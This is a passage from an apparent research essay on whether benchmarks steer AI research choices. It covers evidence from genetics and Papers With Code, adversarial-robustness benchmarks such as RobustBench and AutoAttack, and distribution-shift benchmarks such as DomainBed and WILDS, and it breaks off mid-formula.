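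Diseases with a medium link by 2000 were about 10.5 percentage points less likely to have a breakthrough by 2019 than diseases with only weak links, and their breakthroughs came 1.7 years later. The abstract reports 16 points, which is close to the estimate for the diseases that the fewest scientists studied. After the first medium link for a disease, the number of new genes that scientists tried per paper fell by about 24% of its average. The number had not been falling before the discovery, so the discovery is more likely to have caused the drop.

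One of their examples is Tangier disease, which causes extremely low levels of HDL cholesterol. A 1982 study found a moderate link to the gene APOA1, and later research concentrated on it. The cause was a different gene, ABCA1, which scientists identified only in 1999. For Gardner syndrome, an inherited disease of the colon, the early links were all weak. Scientists searched more widely and found the cause in 1991, eight years earlier than for Tangier disease, although the two diseases had received similar numbers of papers.

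Diseases with medium early links may differ from the others in ways that also make breakthroughs harder. To address this, Hoelzemann and colleagues used the fact that scientists can study some human genes cheaply in mice. For some diseases, more of these genes happen to have medium links, so scientists are more likely to find a medium link early. This method gives a much larger effect, a drop of 60 percentage points in the chance of a breakthrough. But its comparison group includes diseases that already had a breakthrough by 2000, which probably makes the estimate too large. The evidence scores also depend partly on how many sources support a link, so a little-studied gene is less likely to score highly.

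The mouse data are closer to the case of benchmarks than early medium links are. An early medium link is only a sign that a gene is promising, while a benchmark gives scientists a measure of success and the means to apply it. Human genes with a counterpart in mice first appeared in the literature 2.6 years earlier than other genes, and scientists were about 27% more likely to have studied them before 2000. This suggests that researchers move towards questions that are easier to study, though some of the difference may arise because genes that humans share with mice tend to be more important.

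It is unclear whether competition would weaken the effect in AI research as it did in the game. The field is crowded, which should encourage researchers to look elsewhere. But a benchmark lets many groups set a record one after another, so latecomers can still earn a reward, and in the game such rewards kept players at the ruby.

### Evidence from AI research

Koch and colleagues analysed 26,691 papers from Papers With Code, a public catalogue of machine-learning research. The papers covered 133 tasks, such as recognising faces or judging the sentiment of a text. For each task, they calculated the Gini coefficient to measure how unevenly the papers used the available datasets. It is 0 if papers use all datasets equally and 1 if they all use the same one.

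Between 2015 and 2020, the coefficient rose by 0.113, after adjusting for the size and age of the tasks. By 2020, the median was 0.60, which is also the coefficient for three datasets if papers use them seven times, twice and once. The trend was weaker in NLP, where its direction depended on the statistical model.

The concentration was not due to a shortage of new datasets. In more than half of the tasks, at least 62.5% of the datasets had been created for that task, yet at least 57.8% of the papers used datasets borrowed from other tasks. In image generation, only about 7% of papers used a dataset made for that task. Across the catalogue, datasets introduced by twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all uses.

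These findings show that researchers gather around a few familiar datasets, but they don't show that datasets determine the choice of problem. Koch and colleagues measured concentration within each task, after researchers had chosen it. A field could have a coefficient of 0.9 for every task and still divide its effort sensibly between tasks. Borrowed datasets are better evidence that benchmarks reshape a question, since a dataset made for recognising objects may not be a good test of a program that draws them. Koch and colleagues say they have no evidence on whether the institutions behind the main benchmarks shape the research agenda. They also give good reasons for some concentration, such as that many people have to use a benchmark before anyone can tell how good it is.

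Newer data on language models show a similar concentration. In *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem*, Cebrian, Kito and Castro Fernandez (2025) scored each benchmark's influence by its citations and its popularity on GitHub, then divided the score among the institutions that built it. The Gini coefficient across institutions was 0.89. In their simulation, influence became less concentrated when new benchmarks appeared more often, while stronger penalties for overfitting made little difference. But the simulation's results depend on the rules they gave it, and the data show which institutions have influence but not what effect that influence has.

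Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, make a stronger causal claim, based on interviews, archives and counts of papers. In their account, AI researchers judged each other's work on many qualities until the late 1980s, mainly through peer review and slow agreement on theory. From 1987, government funders pushed them to compete on prediction accuracy instead. After 2012, deep learning took over because it could turn more data and computing power into better scores. Koch and Peterson call the result a monoculture, in which building ever-larger models crowded out other approaches. The literature review *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) lists support vector machines and Bayesian networks among the methods they describe as fading after about 2014.

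Gururaja and colleagues' interviews support parts of this history. One researcher remembered that DARPA used to fund wild ideas that might produce a breakthrough, but wanted to see metrics every year after a new director arrived in 2001. Some interviewees blamed this culture for the lack of funding for neural networks until 2011. Others were glad of the change because benchmarks had helped the field abandon elegant methods that didn't work. If both groups are right, benchmarks held neural networks back at first and later made them dominant.

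Most of this evidence concerns the choice of method. A researcher who switched from support vector machines to deep learning may have kept working on the same problem. Nobody can compare AI with a version of the field that had the same data and computing power but no benchmarks, either. A later version of the work, *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, describes how benchmarks rewarded accuracy, which favoured deep learning, and how deep learning produced models so hard to understand that researchers had to rely more on benchmarks.

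Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) took a more direct approach in *The Trust Paradox*, interviewing eight computer scientists about leaderboards for language models. Five of the eight had barely heard of them, and seven mainly relied on colleagues' recommendations when choosing a model. All three NLP researchers said that reviewers expected comparisons with the best existing models, while those in human–computer interaction and in systems and privacy reported no such pressure. This suggests that the effect depends on a field's publishing habits. But Sadeghi and colleagues mostly asked how people choose a model for their work rather than a research problem, and they don't claim that the eight are representative.

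One NLP researcher in the study used leaderboards to find areas where models did badly and worked on those instead. Vivalt, in *On Benchmarks*, expects a similar response from some social scientists, who may move to topics without benchmarks because weak work is harder to detect there. Researchers also get credit for being first, and a new topic is unlikely to have a benchmark yet. A benchmark can therefore drive some researchers away from a topic while attracting others, and a count of papers would show only the net effect.

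### Rival explanations

Even if most papers on a topic use the same benchmark, the benchmark may have had little to do with the choice of topic. Researchers may have chosen the topic because it was tractable, which is the streetlight habit that Sharkey and colleagues describe, and tractable problems also attract benchmarks. Interpretability offers well-defined projects with quick feedback, which many other AI safety questions do not, and that could attract people without any leaderboard. In the worked example, if the chance of a result on A had been 0.6 even without the benchmark, the benchmark would have had no effect.

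The two explanations overlap in practice because a benchmark can make a problem more tractable. The benchmark's effect is only the part of the improvement that it added. Estimating that effect would require comparing problems that were about equally tractable before any of them had a benchmark.

Access to models could also explain much of the pattern. Researchers can't study a model's internal values without its weights, the numbers that make it up, and many companies don't release them. Cebrian and colleagues found that three-quarters of the large models released in 2019 had open licences and downloadable weights. That share then fell sharply and partly recovered, but about half of new models were still closed or had unclear terms. Outside researchers may work on a small, old model because it is the best one available to them.

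If access matters most, work on a topic should increase when a suitable model comes out, and if benchmarks matter most, it should increase when the benchmark does. But the model and the benchmark are sometimes released together. AuditBench, for example, gave researchers both models to study and a way to score tools on them, so a rise in auditing research after its release could be due to the models, the scoring or both.

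Benchmarks may also follow interest. People who build one want others to use it, so they have good reason to choose a topic that is already growing. According to Cebrian and colleagues, new benchmarks for language models surged in 2023, the same year that the number of new models passed 180. The models probably created much of the demand for tests. Some of Gururaja and colleagues' interviewees give a similar explanation for the rise of benchmarks in NLP around 2000. They recall that the field had grown too large for people to judge each other's work through personal contacts, so they needed another way to track progress.

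The effect of benchmarks on which problems researchers choose is less well established than some critics suggest. Lotfi and colleagues write that recent analyses confirm it, and cite a study of sixty language-model benchmarks in which top scores had often approached the maximum. When that happens, researchers tend to build a new benchmark. This shows that they are attached to using benchmarks to measure progress, but not which problems they would have studied without them. Lotfi and colleagues also cite evidence that AI research has narrowed and that work involving private companies is less diverse, but commercial funding could cause this narrowing even without leaderboards.

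### A study that could measure the effect

None of these studies isolates the effect of a benchmark on the choice of problem in interpretability or robustness. A study could do this by comparing topics before and after a benchmark's release, using topics that did not get a benchmark as controls. The controls would need to be similar in prior growth, access to models and rated difficulty.

Suppose that a topic makes up 4% of new interpretability projects before its benchmark comes out and 9% two years later. A comparison topic goes from 4% to 6% over the same period. The estimated effect is

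(9 − 4) − (6 − 4) = 3 percentage points.

Subtracting the second change removes growth that both topics would have had anyway. Researchers should also check how fast each topic was growing in the several years before the release, as Hoelzemann and colleagues did for genes. If the first topic was already growing faster than the second, the benchmark was probably, at least in part, a response to existing interest.

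This calculation can still overstate the effect if the benchmark draws people away from the comparison topic. If the comparison topic would have reached 7% without the benchmark, the true effect on the first topic is only 2 points, because the comparison topic's loss added a point to the estimate. It would help to track individual researchers and to use several comparison topics, including some too distant to lose many people.

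The researchers would also have to decide what counts as a project on the topic. Searching for the benchmark's name will turn up papers that use it only to report a result, while searching for the topic's usual terms may miss older papers, because a popular benchmark can change what people call a problem. A better method would be to have readers classify each paper by its research question, with benchmark names removed.

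The best events for studying how benchmarks affect the choice of project are ones that nobody expected. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) dates the shift to deep learning from a December 2012 conference where AlexNet's inventors presented it. Mainstream machine-learning researchers largely did not anticipate the shift, so few of them could have changed their plans in advance. But AlexNet was a new method on an existing benchmark, so comparing research before and after 2012 would mostly show how a method's success affects research.

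A funder could produce cleaner evidence by holding a competition for new benchmarks and funding a random selection of the proposals that are nearly equal in quality. Later differences between the funded and unfunded topics would then be due to the funding or to chance. The main difficulty would be detecting a small effect, because a competition might have only ten or twenty such proposals and some of the losing applicants would build their benchmarks anyway.

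A survey experiment would be cheaper. Researchers could choose between pairs of invented projects that vary at random in importance, chance of success, access to models and whether a benchmark exists. Their choices would show how much importance they would give up for a benchmark, all else being equal. People may choose differently when their own careers are at stake, so it would be best to compare their answers with the projects they actually start.

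To judge whether a shift was a mistake, the researchers would also need to estimate what people had given up. They could ask experts who don't know which topics have benchmarks to rate the value of a result on each topic and the chance of getting it. If the projects people gave up would mostly have been worth three times as much as the benchmarked ones but were only a tenth as likely to succeed, the benchmark helped people use their time better.

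## Small image perturbations as the standard robustness problem

Research on defending image classifiers is probably the clearest case of a field settling on one measurable version of its question. In that version, an attacker may slightly change every pixel of a small photograph, and the score is the share of photographs that the classifier still labels correctly. The task began as a toy problem that was easy to score. Scores have since risen substantially, but there is little evidence that the gains protect against attackers who follow other rules.

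### The task and its score

A CIFAR-10 photograph has 32 by 32 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255. In the standard task, the attacker knows everything about the network and may raise or lower each of these 3,072 values by at most 8. Researchers usually rescale the values to run from 0 to 1, so they write the limit as 8/255. This is a norm-bounded perturbation, measured by the largest change to any single value (the ℓ∞ norm).

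Let *f* be the classifier, *x* an image, *y* its correct label and δ the attacker's change. Then

robust accuracy = share of test images for which *f*(*x* + δ) = *y* for every δ with max |δⱼ| ≤ 8/255.

Researchers can't check every allowed change to an image for a large network. They instead run an attack, a program that searches for a harmful change, and count the correctly classified images for which it finds none. This gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a weak attack misses harmful changes that exist. Suppose a classifier labels 90 of 100 images correctly and an attack finds harmful changes for 20 of those. Its measured robust accuracy is 70%. If a better attack finds harmful changes for 45, the figure drops to 45% for the same classifier.

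The usual attack uses the network's loss, a number that is high when the network's answer is badly wrong. The attack calculates whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the loss, and moves the value a small step in that direction. It then trims any change that exceeds the limit, and repeats these steps.

Adversarial training, the most successful defence, includes this attack in the training process. Ordinary training adjusts the network's weights θ to make the average loss on the training images small. Adversarial training makes the loss small after the attacker has done their worst:

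minimise over θ the average of [ max over |δⱼ| ≤ 8/255 of *L*(*f*θ(*x* + δ), *y*) ].

Adversarial training attacks each batch of training images and then adjusts the weights so that the network labels the altered images correctly. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) follows the common practice of taking ten attack steps per image, so each round of training takes about nine times as much computation. Adversarial training directly optimises the benchmark's score on the training images, except that it uses a smooth loss instead of a count of errors.

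### How a toy problem became the default

In his 2018 lecture *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Ian Goodfellow explained why researchers began testing classifiers on slightly altered images. They wanted to test classifiers on images outside their datasets, but paying people to label every new image was slow and expensive. If a change is too small to turn a cat into anything else, the altered image can keep the original's label, and a computer can score the classifier's answer without human help.

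By this reasoning, the limit should be as large as possible without changing what the image shows. Goodfellow considered it a misconception that the changes had to be invisible. He preferred the ℓ∞ norm because it stops an attacker from concentrating the change on a few pixels, for example to draw an extra stroke on a digit. In his MNIST example, one handwritten 4 was 2.83 from a 9 in straight-line distance, while a 4 with random noise added was 4.8 from the original. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the noisy 4 was 0.3 from the original and the nearest pair of different digits was 0.76 apart, so a limit between those values could allow the noise without allowing one of those digits to be turned into the other.

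Goodfellow called the small-perturbation task "the drosophila of adversarial machine learning", after the fruit fly that biologists use because it is easy to study. He said it was irrelevant to most practical purposes. He had hoped that a simple idea would solve the toy problem and also work on inputs that nobody could score automatically. Instead, the best results came from optimising the score directly, and the defences did not work outside the limit on perturbation size.

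Goodfellow also co-wrote the 2018 critique by Gilmer and colleagues, which covers about 70 papers on defences. In nearly all of them, the attacker started with a randomly chosen image and could change it only up to a set limit. Gilmer and colleagues took the number of papers as evidence that quantifiable "rules of the game" make follow-up research easier. This is an informed judgement from people who helped create the task, but they didn't measure the effect. Goodfellow's lecture suggests that the task was also popular because it looked simple, yet almost nobody could solve it.

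The simple scoring rule was enough to cause this concentration without the main leaderboard, RobustBench, which appeared two years later. By 2021, researchers had written more than 3,000 papers on adversarial examples, and *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) still described the field as focused largely on small, norm-bounded changes. The paper agreed that simplified problems can help research progress, but advised against relying too heavily on any one of them.

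### The argument that the task models no real attacker

Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system in which an attacker would need to change a given image imperceptibly, but found no compelling example. Someone who streams a boxing match illegally has to get past a copyright filter, but viewers will tolerate a cropped picture or a recording of a television screen. A spammer who puts an advertisement in an image can design it from scratch, so it doesn't have to resemble an original.

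Papers on defences often used the example of an attacker who subtly alters a stop sign so that a self-driving car misreads it. Gilmer and colleagues pointed out that the attacker could knock the sign over or put a bag over it. This takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. Signs also blow over in the wind, so a safe car has to cope with a missing sign anyway. A classifier that resists subtle changes but misreads ordinary signs more often might make the car less safe.

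They also described an attacker who changes nothing and just submits ordinary images until the classifier gets one wrong. Many defences make this easier because they increase the number of ordinary errors. The best model on RobustBench mislabels 6.32% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images, while the best ordinary classifier mislabels 0.5%. If an attacker submits ten random images, the chance of at least one error is

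1 − 0.9368¹⁰ ≈ 48% for the defended model, and

1 − 0.995¹⁰ ≈ 5% for the ordinary one.

Part of this difference comes from the two models' designs, not the defence. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the 98 defended models on RobustBench's main CIFAR-10 list with several kinds of undefended model. On unaltered images, the defended models were on average 12 percentage points less accurate than the best undefended classifier, but only 7.6 points less accurate than undefended models with the same or a similar design.

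Goodfellow disagreed with his co-authors about how to weigh these errors. He argued that a security engineer should care less about how many errors exist than about how easily an attacker can find them, repeat them and reuse them on other systems. The right trade-off then depends on how often attacks happen. Suppose a share *p* of inputs are attacks within the 8/255 limit, and that the best ordinary classifier fails on all of them. RobustBench's leading model has a robust accuracy of 73.71%, and it loses 5.82 points on unaltered images, so it makes fewer errors overall when

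*p* × 73.71 > (1 − *p*) × 5.82,

which means when *p* is above about 7.3%. Goodfellow reported a similar threshold of 7.1% for a defence on ImageNet. Both calculations assume that attackers respect the limit. If they don't, the defended model gains less from its training and still makes the extra errors.

Even within the standard rules, many published scores were too high. Gilmer and colleagues counted 18 defences that later tests showed were weaker than reported. A common cause was gradient masking, in which a defence deprives the attack of useful information about which way to change each pixel. The harmful changes still exist, but the attack can't find them. A warning sign is a defence that seems to do better against a more powerful attacker, which shouldn't happen if the test is sound.

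Some of these failures were useful because researchers developed stronger attacks to expose them. Many of these researchers wrote *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), which explains how to test a defence. Its main advice is to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works and to design attacks specifically against it. The researchers considered testing with standard attacks alone to be of very limited use.

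Gilmer and colleagues also tested what happens when the attacker ignores the limit on perturbation size. Nobody had broken the best MNIST defence under the standard rules, but its accuracy fell to 0% when they changed only the background of each image, leaving the digit easy to read. They also drew a line across each image at a random angle, which requires no knowledge of the network, and typically needed about six attempts to cause an error.

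### Better measurement of the same quantity

Testing every defence with a tailored attack takes expert time, so Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein built an automatic test called AutoAttack, described in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (2020). It runs four attacks in sequence, each on the images that the network still classifies correctly after the previous ones. Two follow the gradient and shorten their steps when they stop making progress. Another looks for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, and the last uses only the network's outputs, so gradient masking doesn't stop it.

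The test also corrects a fault in the usual loss. When a network is extremely confident, the gradient can be so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and the attack stops making progress. Croce and Hein showed this on a published CIFAR-10 defence. Dividing the network's raw outputs by a constant did not change its decisions, but it restored the gradient, and the measured robustness was much lower. One of the test's two gradient-based attacks therefore uses a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the outputs.

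Croce and Hein (2020) ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. In all but two cases, the robust accuracy was lower than the original paper reported, and for 13 models it was lower by more than ten percentage points. They proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences and didn't claim it was the strongest possible attack.

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) turned this test into a leaderboard, *RobustBench*. They excluded defences that have zero gradients, behave randomly or run an optimisation procedure for each input, because these often defeat standard attacks without being much more robust. They acknowledged that these exclusions could bias the leaderboard. They invited other researchers to submit tailored attacks, and the site uses the lowest known score for each model.

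The tailored attacks change both scores and rankings. One defence had a published robust accuracy of 52.4%, but AutoAttack reduced it to 18.5% and a more persistent attack reduced it to 7.4%. Another model scores 75.28% under AutoAttack, the highest figure on the list, but ranks second because a tailored attack lowers its score to 73.10%. Three published defences score below 0.3%.

The records on RobustBench for CIFAR-10 and the 8/255 limit show how far the field has come. The list has no new record for 2022:

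| Year of publication | Accuracy on unaltered images | Best robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended model | 94.78% | 0% |
| 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2021 | 92.23% | 66.56% |
| 2023 | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The 2024 record still led the rankings that *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) listed this June, and none of the 98 defended models that Bunzel examined dates from after 2024. Researchers still work on the task. For example, *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) presents its main results on CIFAR-10 and the similar CIFAR-100, and uses AutoAttack as its most reliable test. The lack of new records might be partly due to the computation required, since training the leading model took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations.

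AutoAttack and RobustBench made it much harder to publish a false score, but they kept the limits on the attacker from earlier papers. Croce and colleagues warned that a good score does not guarantee safety in the real world. The best RobustBench entries in 2021 still used variants of adversarial training, which optimises the score directly, with additions such as extra data.

### How the best model compares with people

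The 2024 record comes from Bartoldson and colleagues, who wanted to know whether larger models and more data would eventually solve the task. They trained networks with between 6 million and 316 million adjustable weights on up to 100 million artificial images that resembled CIFAR-10. They then fitted formulas that predict the loss from the number of weights *N*, the number of images *D* and the quality of the images. For perfect artificial images, the main formula reduces to

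*L* = *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β + *E*.

The first two terms shrink towards zero as the network and the dataset grow, but *E* stays constant. It corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90%, so the formula predicts that no amount of scaling would take this method to 100%. Even reaching the human level would take roughly 10³⁰ operations, at least a hundred million times as many as the leading model used. This is a very long extrapolation, and a better training method could change these estimates, but two different formulas fitted to the results gave similar limits.

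To find out why the limit was below 100%, Bartoldson and colleagues had three members of their team and GPT-4 label the 2,629 attacked images that their best model got wrong. If people would have labelled the other 7,371 images correctly, the three members' average accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%, which implies about 64% on the 2,629 images alone.

The low figure suggests that some of the attacks had changed what the image showed. Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the images invalid because too few labellers recognised the original object. In 39% of these, the model and most of the people gave the same wrong answer. One attack, for instance, had altered a picture of a horse until people no longer saw a horse. Goodfellow's scoring method assumes that altered images keep their labels, and this appears to be false for about 7% of the test set at 8/255 when the attack targets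 a strong model.

Removing the invalid images raises the model's score to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%. The gap stays at about 17 points, so invalid images don't explain why models do worse than people.

The human figure comes from three researchers on the same team, a small and unusual sample, and does not measure human robustness. The attack was designed to fool the network, and one designed to fool people could lower their accuracy further.

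### Whether the standard attack is too easy to detect

A different criticism is that a real system could simply reject the attacked images. Lorenz, Harder and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting AutoAttack Perturbations in the Frequency Domain*, broke images down into patterns that repeat at different scales, much as one can break a sound down into low and high notes. AutoAttack's changes are hard to see in a photograph but leave clear traces in these patterns. A simple classifier trained to recognise the traces caught every attacked CIFAR-10 image at the 8/255 limit, though it did worse on smaller changes:

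| Largest change | Attacks that fool the undefended network | Attacked images the detector misses | Attacks that succeed undetected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 2/255 | 93.1% | 5.3% | 4.9% |
| 1/255 | 49.6% | 22.7% | 11.3% |
| 0.5/255 | 12.3% | 46.7% | 5.8% |

The last column is the product of the two before it. An attacker facing this detector would do best with a change of about 1/255, and would succeed only 11.3% of the time. On ImageNet, however, a change of 1/255 fools the undefended network almost every time, and 43.6% of the attacks succeed undetected.

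In a follow-up, *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2022), Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues argued that the standard attack is unrealistically strong and that results on tiny images may not carry over to larger ones. They found that two older attacks were much harder to detect, and that roughly half of the images these attacks altered got past the detector on CIFAR-10.

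These experiments don't show that detection would work against a determined attacker. The attacks were not designed to avoid the detector, and Carlini and colleagues regard success against an attacker who doesn't know about the defence as the bare minimum. An attacker who knew about the detector could try to leave weaker traces. The 2021 paper lists the detector's performance against new attacks as an open question. Both papers also used undefended networks.

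The criticism does show that the score is narrow. A real system could refuse to answer or ask a person to check an image, but robust accuracy gives no credit for either. Lorenz and colleagues had to define their own measure because a detector didn't fit the standard one. A researcher who wants a place on the leaderboard therefore has reason to work on classifiers that always answer, even if a system that sometimes refuses would be safer.

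### What the gains were worth

Carlini and colleagues, including Goodfellow, accept that small changes are a poor model of real attacks but still defend the task. They argue that a model that fails against small changes will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers too, although resisting small changes doesn't imply that it will resist those attackers. Croce and colleagues likewise call robustness to small changes necessary but not sufficient.

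The argument is sound when the realistic attacker can make every small change and others besides. Adding options can't make an attacker weaker, so

accuracy against the realistic attacker ≤ accuracy against the small-change attacker.

A score of 44% then rules out good performance against the stronger attacker, while 74% leaves it possible. But many real attackers lack some of the abilities that the benchmark grants. Someone trying to fool a car's camera with paint can't adjust individual pixels and usually doesn't have the network's weights. A model could fail the benchmark and still be reasonably safe from that person, so passing it isn't necessary in every setting.

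Even where robustness to small perturbations is necessary, further gains may not be worth the effort. If a model's accuracy is 0% against an attacker who alters the background, raising its accuracy under small perturbations from 67% to 74% doesn't hinder that attacker. The gain is modest even against an attacker who stays within the perturbation limit but can try several images. If failures are independent, an attacker with three attempts would fool the 2021 leader about 71% of the time and the current leader about 60% of the time. It is hard to think of a developer who would reject the first model as unsafe and accept the second.

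The research also showed that adversarial training makes a network less sensitive to tiny changes but somewhat less accurate on unaltered images. Perhaps most usefully, researchers learned to distrust any defence that nobody had seriously tried to break. This lesson applies to defences against any kind of attacker.

Croce and colleagues found that models with higher robust accuracy tended to do better on several natural changes to images. But models trained against the standard attack were usually worse at recognising unfamiliar kinds of image, and their stated confidence was a less reliable guide to their accuracy. Before correction, their average error in confidence was 21%, compared with 4% for an undefended model.

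The evidence on other attackers is mostly discouraging. According to Goodfellow, people could break the best MNIST defence just by measuring the size of a change differently, and defences with mathematical guarantees had the same weakness because each guarantee covered only one kind of change. Those results date from 2018, and today's leading CIFAR-10 models may do better. Croce and colleagues cite several studies in which training against small changes also helped against kinds of change not seen in training, so it probably has some benefit outside the limit.

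The original toy problem also remains unsolved, despite a decade of work on a precise, popular and easy-to-run benchmark. In *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (2025), Rando, Zhang and colleagues describe it as "largely unsolved" and argue that the equivalent problems for language models are even harder.

Gilmer and colleagues suggested a more informative test, in which researchers choose several kinds of changes that leave an image's content intact, such as altered backgrounds or added lines, and withhold some kinds from training. Running the RobustBench models on the withheld changes would show whether higher-ranked models better resist attacks they were not trained against.

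## Distribution-shift benchmarks and scores that follow general capability

Image classifiers also fail when nobody is attacking them. A network trained to find tumours on tissue slides from a few hospitals may do much worse at a hospital that stains its slides differently. This is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model is trained on and the data it is used on. Researchers have built several benchmarks for distribution shift, and many methods designed to handle it were no better than careful ordinary training. Models that were more accurate in general usually did better under shift too. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) similarly found in *Safetywashing* that scores rose with general capability on about half of the AI safety benchmarks they examined.

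### ImageNet-C, DomainBed and WILDS

To build ImageNet-C, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, damaged ImageNet photographs in 15 ways, including blur, snow, fog and noise, at five levels of severity. Their main score divides a network's errors on the damaged photographs by AlexNet's. A second score first subtracts the errors that each network makes on clean photographs:

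relative error = (network's corrupted error − its clean error) / (AlexNet's corrupted error − its clean error).

Suppose AlexNet's error rate rises from 44% on clean photographs to 75% on damaged ones, and a newer network's rises from 24% to 58%. The newer network does better on the main score (58/75 = 77%) but worse on the relative one (34/31 = 110%). The real figures for ResNet-50, a later network, were 76.7% and 105.0%. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that the progress from AlexNet to ResNet came mostly from better accuracy and that robustness had barely changed. Some newer designs did improve robustness, such as ResNeXt-50, which had about the same clean error as ResNet-50 but a relative error of 88.6%.

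DomainBed covers a different kind of shift, in which a model trains on several domains, such as photographs, paintings and cartoons, and then classifies images from a domain it has never seen, such as sketches. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) combined seven existing datasets of this kind into one testbed. Researchers had already been working on the problem for a decade, so DomainBed wasn't the reason they took it up.

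Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz doubted that all these datasets were realistic, because someone who wanted to classify cartoons could just label a few. They suggested medical images from different hospitals as a better test. A few months later, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) released *WILDS*, ten datasets with shifts from real applications, including hospitals, wildlife cameras and satellite images. On the tumour task, accuracy was 93.2% at the training hospitals and 70.3% at a new one.

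A drop like this can also occur because the new data are harder. Where they could, Koh and colleagues checked for this by training a second model partly on data from the test domains. In a task that involves finding heads of wheat in photographs of fields, a model trained on data from some of the test regions scored 63.3%, compared with 49.6% for one trained without them, so the shift itself lowered the score by about 14 points.

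The builders of WILDS left out datasets on which the shift did little harm to performance, such as object recognition for self-driving cars in different locations, so the benchmark can't show how often shifts harm performance in practice. They hoped it would speed up research, partly by "focusing community attention".

### What equal tuning changed

Ordinary training pools the data from all the training domains and minimises the average error. Specialised methods add to this. CORAL, for instance, also pushes the network to represent images from every domain in statistically similar ways. Many papers had reported that such methods beat ordinary training, but the papers differed in their networks, datasets and ways of choosing settings.

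The choice of settings alone can produce a false gain. Suppose two methods are equally good, and changing a setting such as the learning rate moves either one's score at random, with a standard deviation of one point. Researchers who try 20 settings for their own method and keep the best can expect a score about 1.9 points above its average. If they run the other method only once, they can expect theirs to appear better by that amount.

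Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tested ordinary training and eight specialised methods with the same network, the same data and 20 random settings for each test domain. They repeated the whole study three times to measure how much the results varied by chance, training 45,900 networks in total. Ordinary training averaged 67.0% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the best specialised method, CORAL, and 65.5% for the worst.

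Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also considered how researchers choose the best of the 20 settings. The test domain is supposed to be unseen, but some earlier papers didn't explain how the settings were chosen, so test data may have influenced the choice. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz deliberately used test data to choose, the accuracy of ordinary training rose to 68.9%, a larger gain than any specialised method achieved over ordinary training under equal conditions.

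"In Search of Lost Domain Generalization" reported that its version of ordinary training beat the best published results on all four datasets it compared, for example by 85.7% to 84.5% on PACS, which includes cartoons and sketches. The paper attributed this to a larger network, randomly altered training images and careful tuning. It did not claim that methods designed for distribution shift could never help.

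Koh and colleagues found much the same on WILDS. Three specialised methods generally failed to beat ordinary training, and on the tumour task they scored between 59.5% and 68.4%, while ordinary training scored 70.3%. The exception was a task of detecting toxic comments, scored by accuracy on the demographic group where the model did worst. A method that gives extra weight to the group with the highest error raised this score from 56.0% to 70.0%. It could do so because the training data included the group that the model would later struggle with.

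### Results from 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use DomainBed and report small gains on it. *Gradient-Guided Annealing for Domain Generalization* (2025) improves on the previous best by 0.7 points on PACS and 1.8 on TerraIncognita, a set of wildlife photographs. *One-Step Generalization Ratio Guided Optimization for Domain Generalization* (2026) follows the DomainBed protocol on five of the benchmark's datasets.

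Ordinary training remains hard to beat. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) calls its strength a persistent puzzle and lists several studies that found it. One of them, *ERM++* (2023), presents an improved recipe for ordinary training and reports that extra tuning put it ahead of all recent methods on DomainBed. *PAPT++* (2026) compares eight older specialised methods with ordinary training at five levels of difficulty. Ordinary training averages 68.9%, and each of the eight averages within 0.3 points of that.

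Reruns can also reverse a reported lead. *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026) gives both published and reproduced results for CORAL. On photographs and drawings of household objects, CORAL led ordinary training by 68.7% to 66.5% in the published results, but only by 67.3% to 67.1% in the rerun. On TerraIncognita, it went from 1.5 points ahead to 7.4 points behind.

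*Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) credits the 2020 result with turning the field's attention to rigorous evaluation. A strong baseline also made it possible to see which additions helped: ERM++ gained another 0.5% when combined with earlier specialised methods.

Top scores on DomainBed have nevertheless risen a lot, and Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) investigated why in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* Recent methods start from models such as CLIP, which was trained on hundreds of millions of captioned web images. Before any further training, Teterwak and colleagues measured how closely CLIP already associated each test image with its correct label. After training, accuracy was close to perfect on images with a strong association and could be almost zero on those with a weak one. Every method they tested did badly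 on the weakly associated images, and one leading recent method did slightly worse there than a combination of older ones. Much of the newer methods' success came from what the starting model had learned in pretraining.

### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, studied the link between ordinary accuracy and accuracy under shift directly. They trained more than 3,000 models, tested each on ordinary and shifted data, and plotted one accuracy against the other. After a rescaling that stretches differences near 0% and 100%, the points often fell almost exactly on a straight line:

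Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) ≈ *a* × Φ⁻¹(ordinary accuracy) + *b*,

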